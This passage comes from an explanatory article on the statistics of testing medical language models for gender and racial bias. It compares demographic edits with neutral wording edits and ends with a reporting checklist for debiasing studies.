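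Probabilities are more informative than counts of changed answers. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the model still answers yes, so the count does not change.

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical language models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. When they compared the effects with those of neutral edits, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce about six at the 5% level. They also repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment, where four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant effect from neutral edits. The method can still detect bias, since it found gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

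These results don't prove that the models ignore gender. If we treat the two sets of changed answers as independent, the difference between 14.9% and 14.1% has a 95% interval of about −2.4 to 4.0 percentage points. Gender could therefore change up to 4 answers in every 100, which might matter in a hospital. A claim that a model is no more sensitive to gender than to wording needs a margin, just as a claim that debiasing loses no accuracy does.

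An edit can also shift answers in a consistent direction without changing more of them than a neutral edit does. Suppose neutral edits change 14% of answers, half from "treat" to "wait" and half the other way. Changing the patient from male to female also changes 14%, but 10% go from "treat" to "wait" and only 4% go the other way, a net loss of treatment for women in 6% of cases. Yang and colleagues use a regression to estimate the direction and size of such shifts.

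Tests of debiasing need to measure how often neutral edits change the answers, both before and after the intervention. A method that makes all answers more stable will reduce the number that change with gender, even if it does nothing specific to gender. The method of Sakib and colleagues corrects unreliable answers of any kind, so neutral edits would show how much of its gain in consistency between genders comes from general stability.

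### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims a small gain, a smaller gap or no loss of accuracy should report:

- the number of test patients with and without the disease in each group
- the difference between the two models with a paired 95% interval and, for yes-or-no predictions, the number of patients whom only one model classified correctly
- whether each error bar reflects test patients, seeds or data splits
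- the number of training runs and the result of each one
- how many methods and settings the researchers tried, including for the baseline, and which data they used to choose among them
- sensitivity and false positive rate in each group, before and after debiasing
- the change in each gap with its own interval, and whether the researchers chose the groups in advance
- the smallest gap the study could reliably detect
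- the non-inferiority margin, the clinical reason for it and when the researchers set it
- for language models, how often and in which direction answers changed after demographic and neutral edits, before and after debiasing
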